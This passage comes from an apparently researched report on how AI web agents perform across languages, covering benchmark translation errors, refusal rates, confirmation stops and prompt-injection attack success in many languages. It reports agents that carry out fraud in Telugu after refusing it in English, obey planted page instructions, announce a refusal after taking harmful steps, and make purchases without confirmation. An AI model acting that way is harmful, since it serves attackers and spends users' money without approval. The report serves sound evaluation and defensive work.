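About 10 points of the 17.6-point gap between English and French came from the grading program, which followed English conventions for numbers. It read "2.000", where the point marks the thousands, as 2. Correcting faulty questions raised the French score by 8.4 points and the English score by 2.0. The remaining gap was 17.6 − 10 − 8.4 + 2.0 = 1.2 points, or three problems.

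The errors in the faulty questions were often subtle. In one English problem, a glass costs $5, but every second glass costs 60% of that price. The German version said "each additional glass" instead. Four glasses would cost 5 + 3 + 5 + 3 = $16 in English and 5 + 3 + 3 + 3 = $14 in German, so a model that read the German correctly would be marked wrong.

The corrected test may now understate the gap. Peter and colleagues looked for faults in the translated questions that most strong models had failed, then retranslated or reworded them until models could solve them. This could also remove questions that were correct but hard for models in a particular language. GPT-5 also now scores at least 98.4% in all eleven languages, which leaves almost no room for a gap to show, though a harder set of problems might reveal one.

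Translation errors can also have smaller effects. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) studied three sets of exam-style questions machine-translated into European languages. Models' accuracy was 6 to 8 points lower on questions whose translation contained an error. By one count, 63% of the translated results came from such questions, which implies a loss of about 4.3 points overall. This is a correlation, and questions that are hard to translate may also be hard to answer.

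The loss was similar for all the models, so their ranking barely changed. A badly translated test can therefore be good enough for choosing between models but still exaggerate how much worse they all are outside English. Thellmann and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Choenni and colleagues that machine-translated tests may make models look better than they are, especially in low-resource languages.

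The effect was probably smaller here than in *GAIA-v2-LILT* because two of the three sets were multiple choice. A model can often recognise the right option despite a bad translation, whereas an agent has to produce an answer that matches exactly.

### Different websites for each language

*GTA* compares languages using different websites, a problem that better translation can't fix. It automatically generates questions that require information from more than one page of a real website. On these questions, an open-source agent called Browser Use, running on GPT-4o, scored 0% on a German site, 0% on an Italian site and 2.9% on a Japanese one. On the English sites of two American health agencies, the CDC and the NIH, it scored 8.2% and 6.0%. The paper concludes that current web agents are strongly biased towards English.

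Web agents may well be worse in languages other than English, but these scores can't establish it, because the websites and the questions changed along with the language. The German, Italian and Japanese entries in *GTA*'s list of health sites are government ministries, whose sites may be organised very differently from the CDC's. The questions came from each site's own pages, so some sets may have been harder than others.

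The scores on English tasks vary just as much. On questions that combined two English health sites, Browser Use scored 12.5% for the Mayo Clinic and WebMD but 4.2% for Drugs.com and CVS Health. That 8.3-point difference is unrelated to language, yet it is as large as the difference between the CDC and the German site. A second agent, AgentOccam, also did worse on the non-English sites, but it was tested on the same sites and questions, so its results don't help separate their effects from the effect of language.

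The very low scores also create a floor effect. An agent that can't read German and one that reads it well but can't handle questions this hard will both score 0%. Chance could also play a part, depending on the number of questions, which *GTA* doesn't give for these sites. An agent with a true success rate of 6% would score 0% on 35 questions about 11% of the time, but on 100 questions only 0.2% of the time.

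A low English score can also hide a gap, as may have happened with Gemma3-4B in Hindi on *LoWAgent*. Browser Use scores 8.2% in English, so it can't lose more than 8.2 points in any other language, even if it fails every task.

The comparison would be more informative with a stronger agent than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, since people can answer 85% of *GTA*'s questions. It would also help to ask the same questions about both versions of a website that publishes the same pages in two languages.

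### Questions written in Korean

A translated question usually keeps its original subject. If a question translated into Korean is about American highways, an agent can translate it back into English and find the answer on English websites. It may then do well even if it is worse at using Korean websites, in which case the test would understate the gap.

To avoid this, researchers can write questions about local facts in the local language. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 such questions, which native Korean speakers wrote and checked. To answer one, the agent has to identify a poet from question 29 of a Korean-language mock exam held in June 2018, find the poet's tenth collection, and give the title of its thirteenth poem.

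GPT-5.5 answered 45.67% of the Korean questions correctly, compared with a reported 84.4% on BrowseComp, the English test that the Korean one is modelled on. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 30.00%, compared with 83.4%. The two tests have different questions, so these drops of 38.7 and 53.4 points don't measure the effect of language alone. The Korean questions might be harder, or their sources might be harder to find.

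The Korean questions are hard. Native Korean speakers tried 30 of them with a search engine but no AI, with half an hour for each, and solved one. GPT-5.5 solved 15 of the same 30. Since the people's failures weren't due to poor Korean, a model's failures may not be either. BrowseComp's questions are also very difficult for people, so this result doesn't show whether the Korean ones are harder.

Scores also depend on which sources an agent can find. The agents were limited to ten searches per question, through a search service from Perplexity. On the same sample of 100 questions, 20 of which an AI model had written, Gemma-4-31B scored 29% with Perplexity and 17% with another service, Exa. K-EXAONE, a Korean model, scored slightly higher with Exa (15%) than with Perplexity (12%). If a search service doesn't return the right Korean page, an agent can't read it, however good its Korean is. Kim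 and colleagues used Exa for all their agents, so part of the remaining Arabic gap may come from the search service.

Some evidence suggests that reading Korean isn't the main difficulty. The best Korean-made model scored 10.33%, less than half of Gemma-4-31B's 23.33%. This is weak evidence, because the Korean models also had trouble with browsing itself, and one often couldn't produce a valid tool call. The individual failures are more informative, because Lee and colleagues found that many happened after an agent had already found relevant Korean pages. For example, one question asked for a K-pop group that met several conditions. The model looked up the conditions separately, lost track of them, and named a group that didn't meet them all, a mistake it could also have made in English.

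Researchers could measure how much of the difficulty is due to language by first asking the same 300 questions in English while leaving the sources in Korean. Any improvement would come from the command language. They could then give the agent the Korean pages it needs, to see how much of the difficulty came from finding them. Any further improvement from translating those pages into English would be due to the page language. The questions would stay equally difficult throughout.

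### What a controlled test leaves out

The effect of language is easiest to isolate when the task, the website and the grading stay the same and only the text changes. Among the website benchmarks, the one by Monjur and colleagues comes closest to this because its five language versions share their code and database. Native speakers checked the translations. For tasks such as placing an order, the grading program checks the database, so the wording of the agent's answer doesn't matter. It would therefore be a mistake to reduce the gaps on those sites by 61% just because the gap in *GAIA-v2-LILT* shrank by that much.

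But this control makes the tasks less realistic. Monjur and colleagues generated the requests from templates that refer to each product exactly as the site does, so an agent can copy the product's name into the search box. Real customers often use a different word from the shop's, and agents had trouble guessing the shop's word in the shopping tasks that Kuang and colleagues used. The gaps on the matched sites may therefore be smaller than those on real shops.

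Websites in different countries also differ in more than language. A Japanese order form may have a second field for the customer's name in phonetic script, and a Korean site may require an identity check through a local phone number. An agent trained mostly on American sites may never have encountered either step. A translated copy of one site doesn't include these differences, because every version has the same forms in the same order.

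A test on real local sites would include them, but it would again mix the effect of language with that of the site. Asking local people to do the same tasks would help separate the two. People would also do badly on a site that is confusing for everyone, so if only the agent does badly, that suggests a weakness in the agent.

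## Do refusals, confirmation stops and resistance to attack carry over?

Safety behaviour only partly carries over to other languages. When government institutes tested two agents in nine languages, the agents usually refused fewer harmful requests outside English. Resistance to attacks varied more, and in some languages the agents looked safer than in English, perhaps because they couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions. There is much less evidence on whether agents still stop to ask before making a payment. These tests all used general-purpose models, and none varied the language of safety training.

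### Three behaviours and how an agent learns them

A web agent should refuse a harmful task, such as tricking strangers out of their bank details. It should stop at a critical point, where the task is legitimate but the next step needs the user's information or approval. It should also ignore prompt injection, which is text that someone puts in a page to make the agent work for them instead of the user.

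Microsoft taught Fara1.5-4B to refuse harmful tasks by including examples of refusals in its supervised fine-tuning data. The model learns from these demonstrations in the same way as from any others. Safety and instruction-following examples together make up only about 2,000 of the 2 million training samples.

Microsoft distinguishes three types of critical point:

- The task needs personal information that the user hasn't given, such as a phone number. The agent should fill in what it has and ask for the rest, never inventing anything.
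- The task is ambiguous, such as "book me a flight" with no destination.
- The next action is irreversible, such as sending a message or deleting data, and the user hasn't explicitly authorised it.

In a demonstration of a critical point, the correct next action is to ask the user a question instead of clicking. Microsoft lists actions that should make the agent stop if it lacks prior authorisation, including entering card details, signing into an account, completing a purchase and submitting a job application. The system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every task, also contains these rules in English. It limits stops to these cases because an agent that asked about every click would save the user little work.

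In its model card, Microsoft lists prompt injection among the model's known risks but doesn't describe any training specifically against it. A developer could train an agent to resist injection with demonstrations in which a page contains a planted instruction and the agent carries on with the user's task. Microsoft's main advice is to use safeguards outside the model to limit the damage, by running the browser in an isolated container, restricting it to approved sites and letting the user watch and pause the agent. A list of approved sites works equally well in any language.

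The model card gives no rates for refusals, stops or successful injections, even in English. Microsoft's automated safety tests covered harmful content, copyright, unsupported claims and jailbreaks, which are attempts by a user to get a model to break its rules.

### How each behaviour could fail in another language

The failures described here are inferences from how the training works, not measured results.

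Whether an agent refuses depends mainly on the language of the command. English examples of refusing fraud will affect how the agent responds to a Hindi request for fraud only to the extent that the model represents the two requests similarly. Nearly all the other training examples show the agent doing what the user asked, so if the model recognises a Hindi request as a task but not as harmful, it will probably start work. But its base model may already have learned to refuse in Hindi, and a small amount of English fine-tuning might leave that ability intact.

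Confirmation stops depend more on the page language. The last button in a German shop often reads "Zahlungspflichtig bestellen" ("order with an obligation to pay"). An agent that takes this to mean "continue" will place the order without asking the user. An agent could also make the opposite mistake and stop at every harmless "Weiter" ("next").

The command language matters here too, because the agent has to know what the user has authorised. In Spanish, "búscame un vuelo" means "find me a flight", while "resérvame un vuelo" means "book me a flight". Even an agent that stops at the right moment may ask for confirmation in English, and a user who doesn't read English well might approve a purchase without understanding it.

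To resist an injection, the agent has to distinguish the user's words from the page's. If all the commands in its training were in English, an English sentence planted in a page might look more like a command than the user's own request in Hindi. But an attack in a language the agent reads badly may have no effect.

### A joint government test in nine languages

An international network of AI safety institutes and government offices ran the broadest test of these behaviours. Participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity risks (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). The network first published the results in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*,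 2025), so the models are now old.

The multilingual part covered fraud and leaks, with 156 tasks in English and translations into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The two agents used simulated tools instead of web pages, although some tasks came from a browser benchmark. One agent ran on a large closed model and the other on a smaller open one, but the report doesn't name either model.

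The three kinds of task roughly match the three behaviours. In 93 tasks, the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. In 38, the user asked for something ordinary, but a tool returned text with a planted instruction. The remaining 25 were ordinary requests that were ambiguous or carried a hidden risk, such as posting several messages from a file when one contained a password. The agent could pass these by asking for clarification or by doing the task safely.

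The table shows human-assigned pass rates for the languages with the most complete breakdown. The Kiswahili and Chinese rates for the first two kinds of task combine separate results for fraud and leaks.

| Language | Harmful request, large model | Harmful request, small model | Injection, large model | Injection, small model | Ambiguous or risky, large model | Ambiguous or risky, small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
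| English | 49% | 33% | 66% | 8% | 68% | 28% |
| Japanese | 44% | 27% | 58% | 13% | 72% | 35% |
| Hindi | 41% | 31% | 61% | 11% | 56% | 32% |
| Kiswahili | 33% | 13% | 79% | 32% | 72% | 28% |
| Chinese | 31% | 26% | 39% | 16% | 68% | 48% |
| Telugu | 22% | 19% | 53% | 5% | not given | not given |

Both models refused harmful requests most often in English. The large model refused about 5 fewer of the 93 tasks in Japanese than in English, which could easily be chance, but about 25 fewer in Telugu. In one example, the user asked for help impersonating a phone company to trick a customer. Both models refused in English but carried out the request in Telugu.

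Seah and colleagues conclude that agent safety has no consistent pattern across languages. This is true of the test as a whole, but refusals decline more regularly, a pattern not seen for injections or ambiguous tasks.

French came closest to English. The large model refused 48% of the harmful fraud requests in French and 56% in English, while the small model had a higher pass rate in French than in English on all three kinds of task. The French team looked for types of request that an agent would refuse in only one of the two languages and found none. An agent might refuse a request for a manipulative e-mail only in English or only in French, depending on the exact wording.

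The clearest evidence of a language effect comes from the Korean team, which compared attempts at the same tasks in Korean and English. The agent passed in both languages in 62 cases, failed in both in 118, passed only in English in 50, and passed only in Korean in 9. If language made no difference, the 59 cases with different outcomes should have split about evenly. A split of 50 to 9 is very unlikely to be chance, though the people who graded the two languages may not have been equally strict.

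Small gaps in the table mean little. Each model was run only once in each language, some translated tools didn't work properly, and teams sometimes graded the same attempts very differently. For the small model's English attempts at the 25 ambiguous or risky tasks, the Japanese team gave a pass rate of 28% and the Australian team 12%.

A developer can also screen requests with a separate filter before they reach the agent. The Canadian team found that a small filter model, Granite Guardian, flagged 100% of the Farsi fraud prompts and 96.5% of those about sensitive information. The second figure matches 28 of the 29 harmful requests in that category, so the team probably left out the harmless ones. If so, the result doesn't show how many legitimate Farsi requests the filter would block. Filters can also perform worse in languages other than English. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark of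 such filters in African languages, every family of models scored highest in English.

### Caution in chat and in a browser

A model's refusals in chat are weak evidence that it will refuse as an agent. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the same network's earlier tests of chat models in ten languages. The tests used two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, and over 6,000 translated prompts, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

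The best pass rates in the chat test were about 99%, while the best overall rate for any model and language in the agent test was about 57%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the tests used different models and tasks, and the agents lost marks for technical failures on harmless tasks as well as for unsafe behaviour.

An older paper, *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024), compared the same models in both settings. It tested whether they notice when a request conflicts with a cultural norm. Its benchmark, CASA, uses shopping sites and discussion forums and covers norms from 17 countries. In one task, the user wants to buy wine as a gift for a friend in Iran, where alcohol is prohibited. Native speakers from each country checked the norms, and the researchers removed any that people within a country disagreed about widely.

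GPT-4 mentioned the problem in response to 22% of the shopping requests and 47% of the forum requests when it was used as a chatbot, but only 5% and 6% when it was used as a web agent. All the requests were in English, so language can't explain the drop. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an agent concentrates on picking out keywords for the task, such as "wine", and gives less attention to the rest of the request.

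Better instructions restored much of the lost caution. The researchers replaced the original prompt's two worked examples of ordinary browsing with examples of an agent noticing a norm, and told the agent to stop if a request was inappropriate. GPT-4 then noticed the problem in 32% of the shopping requests and 53% of the forum requests. It evidently had the relevant knowledge but often didn't use it while browsing.

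In a second test, the request was harmless but the page was misleading. For example, a user might look for a gift for new parents in China on a site that sells only loudly ticking clocks, which are an unlucky gift there. GPT-4o chose an unsuitable product in 46% of the shopping tasks and relied on misleading comments in 57% of the forum tasks.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates aren't a reliable guide to current agents. But the problem CASA tests is still relevant to an agent trained in English. If a user asks in English for a gift to send to China, an agent that reads and writes Chinese perfectly may still choose the clock, which is traditionally considered an unlucky gift there.

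### Task success and attacks in eleven translations

Hofman and colleagues measured both task success and resistance to attack in a larger set of languages. Their benchmark, *MAPS*, has 805 tasks, each in English and eleven translations. It combines the 165 GAIA questions with 140 maths problems from MATH, 100 software tasks from SWE-bench and 400 tasks from Agent Security Bench.

The agents in Agent Security Bench play roles such as travel agent or system administrator, while an attacker tries to make them misuse their tools. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that work.

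*MAPS* ran one agent per benchmark, three times in every language. It translated the user's instructions but left the tools, documents and web pages in English, so it tests non-English commands in an English environment, not agents on non-English websites. The GAIA agent's web search was also switched off in all languages because the search service limited requests, so the results don't show how well the agent would search the web in Korean or Arabic.

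In these main runs, the GAIA agent used OpenAI's o1 model. Its success rate was 47.4% in English and averaged 35.8% in the other languages, ranging from about 31% in Arabic to 41% in Chinese. To check whether the choice of model explained the differences between benchmarks, Hofman and colleagues repeated the tests with GPT-5-mini in all four agents. They also ran the security tasks with Qwen2-7B, a small open model.

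| Command language | GAIA success, GPT-5-mini | MATH success, GPT-5-mini | SWE-bench success, GPT-5-mini | Attack success, GPT-5-mini | Attack success, Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.3% | 82% | 32% | 32.7% | 48.2% |
| Arabic | 45.5% | 77% | 29% | 42.5% | 51.6% |
| Chinese | 46.7% | 84% | 31% | 58.7% | 44.7% |
| German | 48.8% | 83% | 33% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| Hebrew | 49.7% | 83% | 32% | 40.5% | 57.1% |
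| Hindi | 43.4% | 79% | 30% | 55.0% | 63.3% |
| Italian | 46.3% | 83% | 34% | 39.2% | 59.2% |
| Japanese | 50.9% | 81% | 29% | 56.0% | 48.9% |
| Korean | 43.0% | 77% | 35% | 53.0% | 57.0% |
| Portuguese | 46.1% | 81% | 33% | 57.0% | 63.8% |
| Russian | 44.2% | 81% | 34% | 39.5% | 61.5% |
| Spanish | 43.3% | 83% | 29% | 39.2% | 57.6% |
| Average outside English | 46.2% | 81.1% | 31.7% | 47.3% | 57.2% |

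With GPT-5-mini, attacks succeeded more often in every other language than in English. The success rate was 14.6 percentage points higher on average and 26 points higher in Chinese, or about 104 more successful attacks out of 400.

The riskiest languages differ greatly between models. Chinese had the highest attack success rate for GPT-5-mini but the lowest for Qwen2-7B, below even English. German was among the safer languages for GPT-5-mini and the worst for Qwen2-7B. Hofman and colleagues attribute Qwen's good results in Chinese and Japanese to its training in those languages. This explanation is plausible and would mean that safety depends on the languages a model was trained in, but the experiment can't confirm it because it didn't vary the training.

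An agent's success on ordinary tasks doesn't predict how well it resists attacks in the same language. GPT-5-mini's best GAIA score outside English was in Japanese, where 56.0% of attacks succeeded. Its score in Spanish was nearly 8 points lower, but only 39.2% of attacks succeeded there.

Language had little effect on the maths and software tasks. Hofman and colleagues connect this to how much of the input is in the other language. A GAIA question translated into Korean is almost entirely Korean, whereas a software task is mostly code and a maths problem is partly formulas. Language had a larger effect on the benchmarks with more non-English text, but there are only four benchmarks, and they differ in many other ways.

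Another check supports the researchers' explanation. The GAIA agent lost about 12 points outside English on GAIA, but on the maths problems it lost only 0.1 points by the paper's figure, or 1.3 points based on the average of the scores by language. The gap on GAIA therefore isn't a general weakness of that agent.

### How much of the *MAPS* gap is due to translation?

Native speakers judged 5.8% of the translations they checked to be unanswerable. The gaps were larger, at 12 points on GAIA and 14 on Agent Security Bench, so Hofman and colleagues conclude that faulty translation can't explain the whole loss. The conclusion is reasonable, but the 5.8% leaves out some of the wrong answer keys that Kim and colleagues later found in the GAIA tasks.

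Hofman and colleagues also translated the prompts back into English before giving them to the agent.

| Test | Original English | Other languages | Translated back into English | Agent decides whether to translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA success (higher is better) | 47.4% | 35.8% | 42.0% | 40.9% |
| Attack success (lower is better) | 32.7% | 47.3% | 40.4% | 43.3% |

The 12- and 14-point gaps were measured before this step. After it, gaps of 5.4 points remain on GAIA and 7.7 on the security tasks. The researchers take these remaining gaps as a sign of deeper limits in how agents reason across languages. But the agent was now reading English, so the gaps more likely reflect meaning lost in two rounds of translation, errors in the stored answers, or sensitivity to small changes in wording.

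The wording of a prompt seems to affect whether an attack succeeds. After prompts were translated back into English, the attack success rate was 30.5% for those that had been in Portuguese and 49.0% for those that had been in Japanese. The rate for Hebrew prompts rose from 40.5% to 48.0%.

When the agent received English, the gap shrank by 6.2 points on GAIA and 6.9 on the security tasks, or about half in each case. This reduction is good evidence that the language of the command itself affects both success and safety.

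It isn't clear which safety failure the attacks exposed. Hofman and colleagues write in one passage that they kept the adversarial text unchanged, and in another that direct translations of English attacks worked. If the attacks stayed in English, a non-English command may have made it harder for the agent to prioritise its user's command over the attack. If the attacks were translated, the agent may have been worse at recognising them. A developer would need different training examples to fix each problem.

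### When inability looks like safety

An agent may get a good safety score in a language only because it can't follow instructions in that language, including an attacker's.

In the joint government test, an agent passed an injection task if the attack failed, whether it had recognised the attack or simply not understood it. For harmful requests, only an outright refusal counted, so an agent that tried to commit fraud and botched it failed. Both models refused fewer harmful requests in Kiswahili than in English, yet passed more injection tasks. The small model, whose developer doesn't list Kiswahili as a supported language, passed 8% of injection tasks in English and 32% in Kiswahili. Inability is a likely explanation, though the Kenyan team didn't test it.

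The Canadian team saw something similar in Farsi. Tools failed much more often than in English, and agents that began a harmful task often finished it in English but only partly completed it in Farsi. The team concluded that the agents were less capable in Farsi, not more cautious, and expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves. In Telugu, 36% of the large model's fraud attempts ended with the harmful task partly done, compared with 14% in English.

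Not every ignored injection is a language problem. Even in English, agents sometimes copied a planted instruction as if it were ordinary page text.

CASA had the same problem without any change of language. After Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 10,000 questions and answers about culture, it chose unsuitable products in 7% of the shopping tasks, down from 25%. But when the researchers read the attempts, they found that the agents had often just searched for a phrase from the request or stopped early. The same model completed only 3.3% of ordinary web tasks.

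A simple model shows how to separate the two causes. Let c be the share of the attacker's actions that the agent can complete when a user legitimately asks for them, and w the share of attacks that it would go along with if it could. If the two are independent,

attack success = c × w

Suppose an agent can complete 90% of the actions in English and 40% in Telugu, and attacks succeed 27% of the time in English and 20% in Telugu. Dividing each attack success rate by the completion rate (c) gives the rate at which the agent tries to obey the attacker (w), which is 30% in English and 50% in Telugu. The agent looks safer in Telugu because fewer attacks succeed, but it tries to obey attackers more often there.

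To measure c, a tester can pair each attack with a harmless request for the same action, such as sending the file to the user's own address. Recording how far the agent got also helps. An agent that starts an attacker's task but fails because a tool is broken should count as unsafe, and one that never noticed the instruction should be counted separately.

An agent's final message doesn't reliably show whether it acted safely. In the Korean study, some agents warned against a task and then did it, and others took harmful steps before announcing a refusal. Using another model as the judge doesn't solve this. In the joint test, one judge model disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient. They disagreed with people most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a test that relied on them would be least reliable in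 languages where agents may need the most checking.

In *MAPS*, GPT-5-mini did worse on GAIA tasks outside English, but attacks on it succeeded more often, so inability can't explain the rise in successful attacks. If language also caused it to fail at some of the attackers' instructions, then the increase in how often it tried to follow them was even larger than the measured increase.

### Stopping to ask

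None of these tests measured whether agents stop at critical points on non-English web pages. *macOSWorld* tested agents with misleading dialog boxes, but only in English.

The ambiguous and risky tasks in the joint test come closest to testing this, because asking the user was often the right thing to do. The large model passed 68% of them in English and between 56% and 72% in Japanese, Hindi, Kiswahili and Chinese. The French team reports a larger drop, from 72% in English to 52%. With 25 tasks in each language, one task changes the rate by 4 points. The pass rates also don't show how often the agents stopped, because an agent could pass without asking if it did the task safely, and it failed if a tool broke.

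In English, the agents more often asked the user to clarify or confirm, while in Korean they tended to go ahead with the task. Seah and colleagues don't give a count, and the tasks used simulated tools, so this only hints at what might happen at a real Korean checkout. Still, one would expect this failure if agents had learned when to ask mainly from English examples.

When an agent asks for confirmation, the user has to understand the question. On Telugu tasks, 52% of the small model's responses were in English. A test of confirmation stops should therefore check which language the agent asks in, as well as when it asks.

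Ersoy and colleagues varied the training language in their experiment with Fanar, and the base model's restraint in calling tools when none fit carried over from English to Arabic. This gives some reason for optimism, but restraint carried over less well in the version of Fanar with general instruction tuning. Recognising that no tool fits is also easier than recognising that a button on an Arabic page will spend the user's money.

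## What language limits do developers state, and what do they bind?

Microsoft and Amazon say their web agents are made for English, but these statements are mostly warnings and don't forbid using other languages. Google's requirements are stricter, because people who don't meet them can't use the feature. They apply to the user's country and device settings, not to the language of a web page. Only Microsoft's wording seems to cover an English command that leads to a page in another language.

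### Microsoft's and Amazon's wording

In the model card for Fara-7B, Awadallah and colleagues list "English-only support" among the out-of-scope uses. Read literally, this excludes English, the one language that is in scope. Their later warning that other languages "may have degraded performance" makes the meaning clear.

Microsoft is firmer in the card for Fara1.5-4B, the newer model. It puts other languages out of scope because the training data is English-only, and it says that quality is worse for non-English content, where it previously said only "may". It adds that quality varies between English dialects, so a user who writes in Nigerian or Indian English can't assume that the published results apply to them either.

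"Out of scope" is a weaker label than it sounds, because the same list includes any commercial or real-world use "without additional testing and safeguards". A company in Texas that runs Fara1.5-4B untested on English websites is outside the stated scope, as is one in Brazil that runs it on Portuguese websites. The Texan company can bring its use into scope by adding testing and safeguards, but the list makes no such exception for other languages.

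Neither card specifies whether the limit applies to the command, the page or both. The phrase "non-English content" most naturally includes pages.

Amazon's Nova Act is a browser agent that businesses use through AWS, the company's cloud division. The supported languages section of AWS's service card, *Amazon Nova Act*, is a single sentence, which describes the agent as "currently optimized for English-language commands". The section doesn't mention the language of the web pages the agent uses. The card also has a long passage on how commands can vary, such as in their synonyms, formatting, level of detail and dates, but it doesn't mention variation between languages.

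The wording is different again in Amazon's *Nova Act SDK*, the guide to the software developers use to control the agent. "Nova Act supports English" appears as a note under the prerequisites, after the required operating systems and Python version. "Optimized for English" suggests that other languages may work less well, while "supports English" suggests that Amazon takes no responsibility for whether they work. Neither phrase suggests that the software would reject a command in Portuguese.

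The service card also lists fixed limits. AWS caps a task at 100 steps and a browser session at 30 minutes, and accepts commands of up to about 10,000 characters. Developers can't exceed these limits even if they would accept worse results. The same list mentions English as the language AWS optimised the agent for, not as the only language it accepts.

### Google's limits on devices and countries

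Google sets separate language limits for Gemini in Chrome, the assistant built into its browser, and for auto browse, the feature that lets the assistant carry out tasks on websites. The limits for auto browse are narrower.

Google says that people using Gemini in Chrome on a computer must be in a supported region and have their device set to a supported language. As of August 2026, Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome* listed 51 device languages, including Portuguese, Hindi, Amharic and Swahili. The supported regions included Brazil, India, Japan and the United Kingdom, but no European Union member state.

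The lists of supported languages and regions don't match well. Finnish, Danish and Estonian are supported languages, but Finland, Denmark and Estonia aren't supported regions. Neither is Ireland, where nearly everyone speaks English. Egypt and Saudi Arabia are supported regions, although Arabic isn't a supported device language. Hebrew, Urdu and Farsi are missing too, and none of the 51 supported languages is normally written from right to left. The interface layout may partly explain this, but the model's quality in those languages could too.

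Auto browse is available in far fewer places. In November 2026, Google's *Help right where you need it* listed auto browse as available to subscribers to its two higher-priced AI plans in India and the United States, although an older note on the same page still listed only the United States. In December, Google added subscribers to its cheaper AI Plus plan, again only in those two countries. According to McNeal (2026), in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, Google sells this plan in over 160 countries and territories, so most of them don't get the feature.

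Gemini Spark is a Google assistant that can use auto browse for longer tasks. Google opened it to subscribers in more than 160 additional countries but at first limited Spark's new browser features to the United States, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome logins and saved passwords*.

It isn't clear whether auto browse also has a language limit. *Chrome auto-browse* (Kira, 2026), a guide published by the software company eesel, reports that in September Google's help page required an English device language and a US location. The location rule has since changed, so the language rule may have too. *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android* (Dsilva, 2026), Google's August announcement of auto browse on Android phones, limits the feature to US subscribers and mentions no language.

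This matters most in India, where many people use Hindi, Tamil or Bengali on their phones and computers. If the English rule still applies, they have to switch their device to English before an agent will book them a train, even if they then write the request in Hindi.

Such limits can change quickly. In January 2026, Google offered Gemini in Chrome only in the United States, and iPhone users also had to set Chrome to English. Seven months later, the assistant was available on computers in most of the world outside the European Union.

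### From a warning to a restriction

The table sorts the statements by how much they restrict a user.

| Statement | What it limits | Kind of limit | What happens beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B: other languages "may have degraded performance" | Not specified | Warning | The model still runs |
| Nova Act: "optimized for English-language commands" | Commands | Warning | Amazon states no consequence |
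| Nova Act: "supports English" | Not specified | Statement of support | Amazon states no consequence |
| Fara1.5-4B: languages other than English are out of scope | Probably commands and pages | Out-of-scope use | The model still runs, but not for its stated purpose |
| Gemini in Chrome: 51 languages | Device settings | Product restriction | The assistant is unavailable |
| Auto browse: India and the United States | Location | Product restriction | The feature is unavailable |

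A contract could make any of the first four binding by treating use of the agent in Portuguese as a breach. Fara's licence doesn't do this. Microsoft released both generations under the MIT licence, a common open-source licence that lets anyone who obtains a copy "deal in the Software without restriction", including using, changing and selling it. The only condition is to keep the copyright and permission notice with any copy, so the licence doesn't limit the language or purpose of use.

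A developer in Lisbon can therefore run Fara1.5-4B on Portuguese sites, train it further on Portuguese data and sell the result without breaking the licence. In the card for Fara-7B, Awadallah and colleagues also put "N/A" for the acceptable use policy, so no separate policy adds stricter rules for that model. They built it on Qwen 2.5 VL, whose Apache 2.0 licence has no language condition either. A company that hosts Fara for others can add its own terms, but those would bind only its customers.

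The MIT licence also provides the software "as is", without warranty. So the developer in Lisbon may use Fara in Portuguese but has no claim under the licence if it orders the wrong thing.

Nova Act comes with more conditions. Developers who log in with an API key (a password for software) accept the terms of use of Amazon's Nova website, and those who log in through an AWS account are bound by their agreement with AWS. AWS requires all uses to comply with its acceptable use policy. The service card lists surveillance, unlawful decision-making and manipulative practices as prohibited uses, but it presents the sentence about English as a limitation to consider and doesn't connect it to any of the terms.

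Customers can't fine-tune Nova Act themselves, however. A business that finds the agent weak in Portuguese can reword its commands or complain to Amazon, but it can't train the agent on Portuguese examples. It could do so with Fara, even though Fara's stated language limit is stricter.

### An English command and a Portuguese checkout

Suppose an American planning a holiday in Brazil asks an agent, in English, for a bus ticket from Rio de Janeiro to Paraty. The agent reaches a bus company's Portuguese-language website. The checkout page has a field for a CPF (a Brazilian taxpayer number), an option to pay in monthly instalments, and a button labelled "Finalizar compra" ("complete purchase").

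On the most natural reading of its model card, Fara1.5-4B isn't intended for this Portuguese page, but it will keep working on it. It should still stop at critical points, here to ask for the CPF (the Brazilian taxpayer number) and to confirm the purchase if the user hasn't authorised it. Microsoft effectively warns that the model might not stop there when the page is in Portuguese.

The command to Nova Act is in English, as the service card recommends, but no statement covers the language of the page. The customer has only general advice, such as testing the agent on the websites it will use and having a person approve financial transactions. Amazon leaves developers to build this approval step into their own software. In a sample command for booking a hotel, Amazon tells the agent to stop when it reaches the page for customer details or payment. The same instruction would make sense for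 the bus ticket, but it only works if the agent can recognise such a page in Portuguese.

For auto browse, an American subscriber with a device set to English satisfies both the country limit and any language limit. According to Google's help page, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Gemini chooses which sites to use, so the user may not know in advance that the task will involve Portuguese. Gemini may ask the user to take over before completing a financial transaction or accepting terms of service. This protects the user only if they can tell what they are agreeing to, and someone who doesn't read Portuguese could easily miss that a fare is non-refundable.

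Someone in São Paulo can't use Google's auto browse, because it is available in only two countries and Brazil isn't one of them. An American can still send the agent to a Portuguese-language checkout page, even though the Brazilian would be much better at catching its mistakes there.

The companies' documents make the user or customer mostly responsible if an agent buys the wrong ticket. Google tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases". AWS makes its customers responsible for testing their applications end to end. None of the companies promises to treat a mistake differently because the page was in another language. Consumer law in some countries may give the buyer rights that these documents don't mention.

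### What evidence the companies give

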